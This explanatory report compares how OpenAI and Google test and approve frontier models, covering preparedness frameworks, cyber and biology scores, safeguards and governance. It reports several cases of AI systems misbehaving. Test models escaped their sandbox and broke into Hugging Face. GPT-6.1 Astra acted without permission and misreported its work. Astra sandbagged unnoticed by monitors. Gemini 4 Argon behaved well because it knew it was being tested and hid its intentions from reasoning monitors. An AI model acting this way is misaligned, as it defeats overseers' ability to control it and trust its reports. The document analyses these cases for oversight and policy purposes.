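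OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published record of the model's tests and safeguards, contains the results. Four biology tests are relevant to the High threshold.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Score that suggests High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
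| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model may be able to answer a question that its safety training makes it refuse. Astra passed the mark on the third test only because of this rule. It passed the mark on three of the four tests overall, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

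The model reached none of the marks on four further tests for the Critical level in biology, which measure how well a model predicts the behaviour of proteins and viruses. But OpenAI had introduced three of these tests only with Astra, and it admits that it found their marks difficult to set, relying on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one of the older tests that OpenAI was retiring, some unfinished versions of the model had worked out how many right answers each question had from a label that the testers had left in the software.

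Astra did much better in cybersecurity. It scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks, though OpenAI suspects it had memorized some of the flaws in training. Tests by OpenAI's own experts were more convincing. They had Astra attack widely used, well-defended software without hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours and took another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version with all its protections. An attack on an operating system took less than 12 hours.

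An outside security company, Irregular, got somewhat less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular classed as "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it gave more weight to its own, more alarming results, which suggests that it was not trying to keep the rating down.

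Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, but this was still below the High threshold for self-improvement.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of trick prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI chose prompts designed to fool the older models. Separate programs check conversations for dangerous content and can block an answer. Another program monitors for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions and can pause or end the session, though it does not cover every way of using the model.

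OpenAI also gives different users different levels of access. In its tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack. The version for vetted security workers, who need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, completed 92%. All these safeguards except the refusal training depend on OpenAI hosting the model.

Outside testers tried to get past the safeguards. Four private companies found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that the nonprofit thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered about one in six of these requests, although some of those answers may have been harmless.

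SAG made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule for the Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, described the new safeguards in a post on 1 September, and released the model two days later under the old framework. This may well have served the rule's purpose, but OpenAI was setting the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

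A further problem, which may matter more for future reviews, is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. When researchers told Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra was following instructions in that case, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security rules less often than its predecessor. But the whole review depends on test scores, which mean little if a model can hide its abilities.

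*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, raises the suspicion that this has already happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. The model's scores on OpenAI's biology tests barely changed, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Sequitur may have used better tests, and another outside group's results were mixed, so this is weak evidence of sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High in self-improvement, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra fell short.

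### How long the tests take

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. During that time, Microsoft was reportedly already trying the model on the public in India.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was one of the first big launches under the Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had a single week for the new tests of catastrophic risk, and that some felt under pressure to meet a launch date the company had already chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine the newest models. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient.

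That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This is consistent with the framework OpenAI published the next day, which commits it to publishing results only for "major deployments". GPT-4.1 probably posed little extra danger, because OpenAI already offered models that were better at difficult reasoning. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a frontier model, and without a system card outsiders have much less evidence to check that judgement.

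OpenAI does not say how long it tested Astra in total. It released the model just under four weeks after its first public warning, on 7 August. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how easily people could monitor Astra, but noted that it had limited time. It did not finish testing Astra as an agent, which would have shown more about whether the model could get round monitors in practice.

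Much of OpenAI's own testing now runs automatically, so the number of days it lasts is a poor measure of how much testing was done. One part of its search for ways round Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip common in AI data centres. Outside testers don't have the same advantage and need time to learn how a new model behaves and to interpret what they find, so a short testing period probably weakens the independent part of the review most.

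### The Hugging Face incident

A review before public release can't prevent harm that a model does earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* notes that Astra was not involved. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

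Before a model at High in cybersecurity could be used internally on a large scale, the framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model able to escape its test environment could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But most of the checks came just before outsiders got access. Testers also have to run a model before they know how dangerous it is, and the framework calls for a version that rarely refuses requests, so a model may be at its most dangerous during safety testing.

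After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work, including two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not continue this work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

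The company then isolated its test environments more strictly and began to monitor what models do inside them, with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, a considerable increase for a company so short of it. Astra also had to pass tests of whether the model behaved as intended before OpenAI's staff could use it widely.

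The new measures were soon tested. On 20 September, a research model in training got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The isolation had failed again. The monitoring worked as designed, but the response was slow given that a model can work much faster than a person. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

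In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a broader change. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also decided that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. The new reviews address the main gap in the old procedure, which was that review waited until a model was nearly ready for customers. Testing itself can still be dangerous, so safety also depends heavily on how well the isolation and monitoring work.

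### Whether leadership can override the advice

Critics object that SAG only gives advice. The executives who can reject that advice are also responsible for OpenAI's revenue and for keeping up with its rivals. Murati testified that Altman misled her about whether a model needed the joint board's review. If accurate, her testimony shows how a chief executive could get round a procedure without openly overruling anyone. SAG also depends on the staff who run the tests. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

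OpenAI argues that its leaders do not have the final say, since the SSC oversees them, and that the procedure has slowed the company down. Its best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued working without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave up the planned launch because of this behaviour, although the model had not crossed a new threshold of dangerous ability and the April 2025 framework did not clearly require the company to hold it back.

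This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release. It doesn't show what happens when SAG and the leadership disagree, because there is no sign that they disagreed about GPT-6.1. In the framework, OpenAI promises to record SAG's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish SAG's recommendations, so the public might never find out if the leadership rejected one.

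OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had withheld GPT-6.1. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems to be a version of the fault that contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, and SAG may have been satisfied with it, but outsiders can't know without seeing SAG's recommendation.

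## Google's ownership of DeepMind and how its releases are reviewed

Google owns DeepMind outright, and everyone with announced authority over the lab's releases works for Google or sits on Alphabet's board. DeepMind has nothing comparable to the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. DeepMind's founders worried about Google's control from the start and spent years trying to win some independence, but they failed. The safety of a Gemini model now depends largely on Google's own procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and on how strictly Google follows it.

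### The purchase and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. The founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google agreed, but never published the board's membership. In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine, 1843, reported that a confidential agreement gave this board control over any AGI that DeepMind built.

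That would have been a great deal of power, but only over a technology that did not exist. The purchase gave Google the final decision on everything else. The founders could still object to how Google used their work or threaten to resign, and Google had good reason to listen, since it had bought DeepMind largely for their expertise. But DeepMind had few releases for anyone to block. It mostly published research and built programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go.

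### The attempt at independence

The founders then negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. The Journal also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

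If the talks had succeeded, DeepMind might have had directors with a legal right to withhold a model from Google. After the talks failed, DeepMind could withhold one only if Google agreed.

The independent board that DeepMind's founders did not get would have been in a weak position, because DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power. OpenAI's directors had full legal independence from Microsoft in November 2023 and still had to take Altman back within days. But an independent board at DeepMind could at least have made a disagreement public, and Google would have needed to negotiate with it.

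### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merged lab built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products. In late 2024 Google also moved the team for its consumer chatbot, the Gemini app, into the lab. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave "fast deployment of our new models" in the app as one reason for the move.

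The merger probably gave Hassabis more practical power to hold back a model, because the people who built and tested Google's best models now worked for him. It also gave him more reason to release one. Before 2023, caution at DeepMind would have had little effect on Google's products, but after the merger, Google's search engine and chatbot relied on DeepMind's new models.

According to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Hassabis demanded and got more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generation in 2024. Google's management gave him this control, and he had no separate legal right to it.

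In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. The messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* describe the chair's job as advisory, and neither mentions a right to stop a release. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time for "the big picture".

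Pichai told the same staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". A flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had already missed its June launch date by months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Kavukcuoglu, the new head of the lab, therefore took over a delayed product under pressure from Google to move faster, though this doesn't mean that he would release something unsafe.

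Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company with several former colleagues. Dean told the New York Times, Nolan reports, that a team outside a public company can make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interests. He was talking about research in general rather than safety, but DeepMind's founders had made a similar argument for independence. Dean's new company still has ties to Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply its cloud computing.

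### The thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. The lab called itself "Google DeepMind" in earlier versions but only "Google" in this one. The change may just be branding, but it is consistent with how Google has gradually absorbed the lab.

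Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a five-step process that begins with risk identification. Google looks for ways a model could contribute to serious harm and works out the minimum capability a model would need for each. If the harm would be severe, that minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

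| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
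| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Google measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the cyber threshold even if older chatbots could already do part of the job. But the threshold is much vaguer than OpenAI's. OpenAI describes particular feats, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and quantifies severe harm. Google does neither for cyberattacks, which gives its staff a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model has reached the threshold.

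The biology thresholds have the same problem. An analyst at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain the difference. The analyst still thinks the tracked levels are a good idea, because they make Google assess a risk before it becomes severe.

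### From early warnings to approval

Suppose Google has trained a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In the second step, the inherent risk assessment, Google assesses what the model could do without safeguards. It has to complete this step before first releasing the model outside the company.

The main tools are early warning evaluations, which test for the routes to harm identified in the first step. For cyberattacks, testers might ask the model to find a flaw in a program and turn it into a working attack. They give it software tools and extra computing power, because a real attacker would do the same.

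Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Because models improve between assessments, the gap is meant to give Google time to prepare before one reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely, with outside experts if Google thinks they are needed, and makes a response plan. The plan will usually involve more safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan can be to move the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test was too easy. It would also be a convenient way to deal with an unwelcome result, and Google doesn't promise in the framework to tell the public when it moves a threshold.

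Later versions of a model get the full assessment only if they are much more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

The third step is to add safeguards, which Google calls mitigations. Some protect the model's weights from theft. For a model at the critical level in cybersecurity, Google recommends a standard it calls Security Level 2+, which includes background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and round-the-clock response to incidents. Google accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal such a model, but it decided against stronger security because it would hold back innovation too much and because defenders could also use AI to protect themselves. The other mitigations limit what users can do with the model. They include safety training, monitoring, identity checks, blocking accounts, and rewards for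 people who report ways around the safeguards.

Google then estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Its staff try to defeat the safeguards and consider how many people will have access, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rival models already make possible. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Since version 3.0, Google has also required safety cases before some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

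In the fifth step, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the model has reached no tracked or critical level, the risk counts as acceptable under the framework without further argument.

The cyber rules are weak for models that Google uses only internally. A model at the critical level in cybersecurity needs strong security for its weights from the start, but the framework requires safeguards against misuse only when outsiders get access. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, three months after Google published version 3.1, involved models that no outsider was using. Google requires a review of high-risk internal uses if a model reaches one of the levels for AI research and misalignment. A model able to escape from a test would quite possibly reach one of those levels too, but the review depends on Google's tests detecting that it has.

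### The exemption for trusted testers

A footnote contains an exception to the rule that testing comes before release. Google may skip the capability assessment for a "low-risk" external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a critical level, the decision must include a safety case.

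This rule is reasonable for a handful of security researchers under contract, who may help Google find problems before a wider release. It is less clear how far the rule extends, because Google defines low-risk releases as small, private and restricted to particular outside groups, but gives no maximum number of users.

Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program as a way to give powerful Gemini models to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. The programme has 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google gave its two latest flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, to these partners first. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Google used the exemption for either model. But 650 organisations could have many thousands of employees between them, and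 that many people would be hard to describe as a small number of testers.

### Who can refuse a release

Google doesn't name the governance function in the framework, but it is probably the Launch Review forum, a body within Google DeepMind that "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). When another part of Google builds a model into an application, such as the Chrome browser, the application goes through separate expert reviews. Microsoft similarly separates the joint review of a model from its own review of the finished product.

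Two other bodies are involved, but Google has not said that either can block a release. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, so it would not normally decide on an upcoming release.

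Google has not published a list of the Launch Review forum's members or said how they vote. Its framework covers governance in a single paragraph, where Google promises clear responsibilities and "escalation procedures". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI analyst objects that this paragraph leaves out who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. The analyst also criticises the rules on outside experts, which don't commit Google to consulting any or to giving them particular information. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

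As things stand, an executive could overrule the forum without breaking any published rule. A published rule naming a body with the right to refuse a release would help, because an executive would have to break a public commitment to overrule that body. The protection would be limited, as at any wholly owned lab. Pichai can replace the head of the lab, and presumably anyone on the forum, so the right to refuse would last only as long as he tolerated it.

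OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisers' advice too, but OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general in writing that a committee can overrule that leadership. Google has made no such promise about the forum. OpenAI also announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while Google does not appear to have named any model that the forum refused. It is therefore difficult to know whether the forum is strict or approves every model it reviews.

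### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 without a model card, the short document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Google researchers had helped invent model cards in a 2019 paper.

Google had also promised governments more than this. Fortune (2025) listed the commitments, including a G7 code of conduct and promises made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments.

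Google replied that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. It called the model "experimental" and said that the model card would follow once the model was generally available, according to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*, which relays an interview with TechCrunch. But Google had already given the model to users of the free version of Gemini, so many people could already use it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer experimental, had no card either. The last model with one was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the year before.

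Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it "meager" and complained that it left out important results, such as whether testers had been able to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. Bankston told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had access. Google was by then calling the model a "preview".

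Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical levels, so the missing card probably did no direct harm. But the model did reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* noted that summer. Google had promised to be open about this kind of result, yet it released the model to the public before disclosing the result. Google's size and reputation did not prevent this, and its head of product for Gemini acknowledged that competition was one reason for the pace of releases. OpenAI, which has very different owners, had a similar lapse only weeks later when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

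### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's reporting has improved a great deal since then. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on the dangerous abilities it had tested for, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had also given the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3, and several private testing organisations assessed the model.

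The results were also becoming more worrying. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the 2.5 model that spends longer on each question, may have reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google released the model to paying subscribers with extra safeguards and continued to study the risk. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

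Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted it to trusted cyber defenders. Google was also giving the US government access under a voluntary scheme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The model card is 14 pages long and the safety report is 217 pages.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the report's main findings. Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, Argon was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level for evading human oversight. The framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level, not when it is approaching one. Still, Google responded with new safeguards, including a system for monitoring the model when it acts as an agent and a team to handle the alerts.

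The blogger welcomed the report's length but found much of it frustrating. The report gave scores without enough context to interpret them, and described the safeguards only vaguely, to protect trade secrets. Google also switched which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. The model card says that adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which tells an outsider very little about those thresholds.

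Two findings cast some doubt on the tests. Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being tested. In one case, Argon decided in its written reasoning not to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This is concerning because a model that behaves well when it expects an audience may behave differently without one. Argon can also often hide its intentions from the programs that monitor its reasoning, though doing so makes it worse at difficult tasks. OpenAI found a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, so both companies rely on tests that their newest models may be able to mislead.

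The blogger concluded that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made reasonable decisions about releases, but that none of them will commit to firm rules. That seems right for Google. Its 217 pages give outsiders far more to criticise than they had in April 2025, but Google still decides alone whether the evidence is good enough. A new California law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, so the improvement may be due as much to legislation as to Google's ownership of DeepMind.

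About two weeks after the restricted launch, Google opened Argon to the public. Two weeks after that, it gave cyber defenders the more powerful Carbon, which is now also generally available, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, scored 42.4%. A single benchmark can't show that Carbon is more dangerous, and the companies' ratings don't correspond because Google has only one level for cyberattacks, while OpenAI has two. A Google model could therefore match or exceed Astra's capabilities without triggering any further category in Google's framework.

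Google built Carbon's safeguards on Argon's and reports that Carbon behaves better. During coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80%, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). In a test that hid malicious instructions in material the model reads, no attacks succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7% against Argon. These results are most relevant to accidents and attacks on users, and less relevant to what a determined hacker could do with Carbon's help.

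### Publishing weights, and the case of Gemma

Most of these safeguards, like OpenAI's, work only while the company controls the weights. Google warns in the framework that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. But the framework doesn't forbid Google from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and Google can set aside the recommended security level if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

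The exception waives only one of the two conditions for releasing a model at the critical level for cyberattacks. A judgement about benefits can replace the requirement that the model's weights be secure enough, but the remaining risk of misuse must still be acceptable. Google would have to show this without being able to monitor users or close their accounts, which would be hard for a very capable model unless similar models were already available for download. But the framework doesn't say how to weigh benefits against risks, and Google's own staff would make that judgement.

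Google has probably never needed the exception for Gemma, its open-weight family. The framework is written for frontier models, which it defines as those whose general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. Gemma models are well behind the best Gemini models of their time. Google says it may also check whether weaker models need a full assessment, but it doesn't promise to do this every time. If a Gemma model reaches no tracked or critical level, Google can publish the weights without showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

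When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had tested whether the model could help someone make harmful substances, because the model had improved at science. It reported that the risk was low. The testing was sensible because Google can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that total downloads of the Gemma family had passed 900 million by August 2026.

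Google applies very different controls to its two families of models, even though the same bodies review both. It first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a vetted group and can still withdraw it, while anyone can keep a copy of Gemma permanently. The controls differ mainly because Gemma is less capable, and that gap may not protect the public for long. Small models have improved quickly, and a future Gemma could reach the level at which Google now restricts Gemini. Google would then have to use its exception, keep the weights private, or argue that other companies' open models had already made the danger unavoidable.

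## Why companies delay or hurry a release: reputation, rivals and governments

A company deciding when to release a model has to weigh the losses that more testing might prevent against the sales it gives up while it tests. The following example uses invented numbers to show how two companies with the same model can sensibly reach opposite decisions.

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a public failure from 10% to 4%. A failure would cost a large company $10 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its other products, so cutting the risk by six percentage points would reduce its expected losses by $600 million. The delay would cost it $100 million a month in sales, or $300 million in total, so the company delays the release.

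A start-up would lose only $0.5 billion, because that is nearly all it has. The same testing saves it $30 million, but the delay costs $60 million, so it releases the model immediately.

Now suppose a rival launches something similar. Customers no longer have to wait for the large company, so its cost of delay rises to $250 million a month, or $750 million over three months. The company releases its model too, although the model is as risky as before.

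| | Expected loss that testing prevents | Cost of three months' delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $600 million | $300 million | Wait |
| Start-up | $30 million | $60 million | Release |
| Large company, after a rival's launch | $600 million | $750 million | Release |

These calculations include harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company ends up paying for it. Suppose a failure would also do $3 billion of damage to people who could never recover the money. The testing would then prevent another $180 million of expected harm. If everyone's losses are counted, the start-up should wait, because the benefit of waiting is $210 million and the cost is $60 million. The large company should also wait, because the benefit is $780 million and the cost is $750 million. Its case for waiting is stronger than that narrow margin suggests, because much of the $750 million is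 money that customers would spend with the rival instead. But neither company has a financial reason to count the extra $180 million.

Courts could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but this works better against large companies, because a start-up worth $0.5 billion can't pay $3 billion in damages.

On this reasoning, a rich corporate owner makes a lab more careful, but only while delay does little harm to the business. The example is simplified. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and testers may find nothing in the extra three months. A rival's launch may also reduce the damage from a failure, because a chatbot's mistakes embarrass a company less when its rivals' chatbots make them too.

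### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But it kept LaMDA largely in-house, and began letting some of the public try a few narrow demonstrations only in August 2022.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google was moving more cautiously because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. Yet in February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and in March it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain.

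Google still risked embarrassment. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Investors may have been reacting as much to the new Bing, which Microsoft had presented the day before, as to the mistake. Google went ahead with the release anyway, six weeks later.

That April, Bloomberg reported that Google's reviewers had judged Bard not ready and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance work, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and that senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental launch. Google still used a smaller version of LaMDA, put users on a waiting list and labelled Bard an experiment, so ChatGPT seems to have affected the timing of the release more than its safeguards.

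Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, called this kind of competition "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

Google may have waited to protect its advertising business as well as its reputation. A chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search results where Google sells advertisements, so before ChatGPT, Google may have had little to lose by waiting. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and a lot to gain from being first, which would help explain why such a large company hurried out its Bing chatbot.

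### Rules that loosen when a rival goes first

Google and OpenAI can each relax their own safety requirements, under their own rules, if a rival has already released something similarly dangerous.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little to the risk people already face. Google can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights than it normally recommends, if the protection at least matches what other companies apply to similar models.

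OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an equivalent clause with more conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its requirements for that type of ability, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
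| What sets off the clause | Similarly capable public models with few safeguards, or similar models with weaker security | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Lowest level the company may drop to | No fixed level for misuse; other companies' level for security | Still more protective than the rival |
| Public notice attached to the clause | None | OpenAI must acknowledge the change and share information to support it |

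OpenAI's policy on rivals' models is clearly better than Google's, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. Google's staff can consider a rival's model along with other factors and never mention it. Google doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for models that might accelerate AI research or escape human control, but it introduces that list with "such as", so its staff could probably still consider them.

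Open-weight models can give hosted labs a lasting reason to loosen their safeguards, because nobody can withdraw them. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can find serious flaws in software, and users soon strip out its limited safety training. When a lab with a similar hosted model considers how much harm its own release would add, it may conclude that strict filters and identity checks would achieve little, because anyone who wants that kind of help can already download it. A careless hosted release could have the same effect, but its developer might repair or withdraw it a month later. The downloadable model stays in circulation, so hosted labs can keep citing it.

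A lab that is well ahead of every downloadable model can't justify loosening its safety rules for the most dangerous new abilities by saying that open models already have them. Its rules would loosen later, as open models caught up.

There is a good case for such clauses. A filter that blocks something freely available elsewhere inconveniences honest users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems, but hardly slows attackers. A lab that kept every restriction whatever its rivals did might also lose customers to a less careful company, which would leave the public worse off. Google notes in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them.

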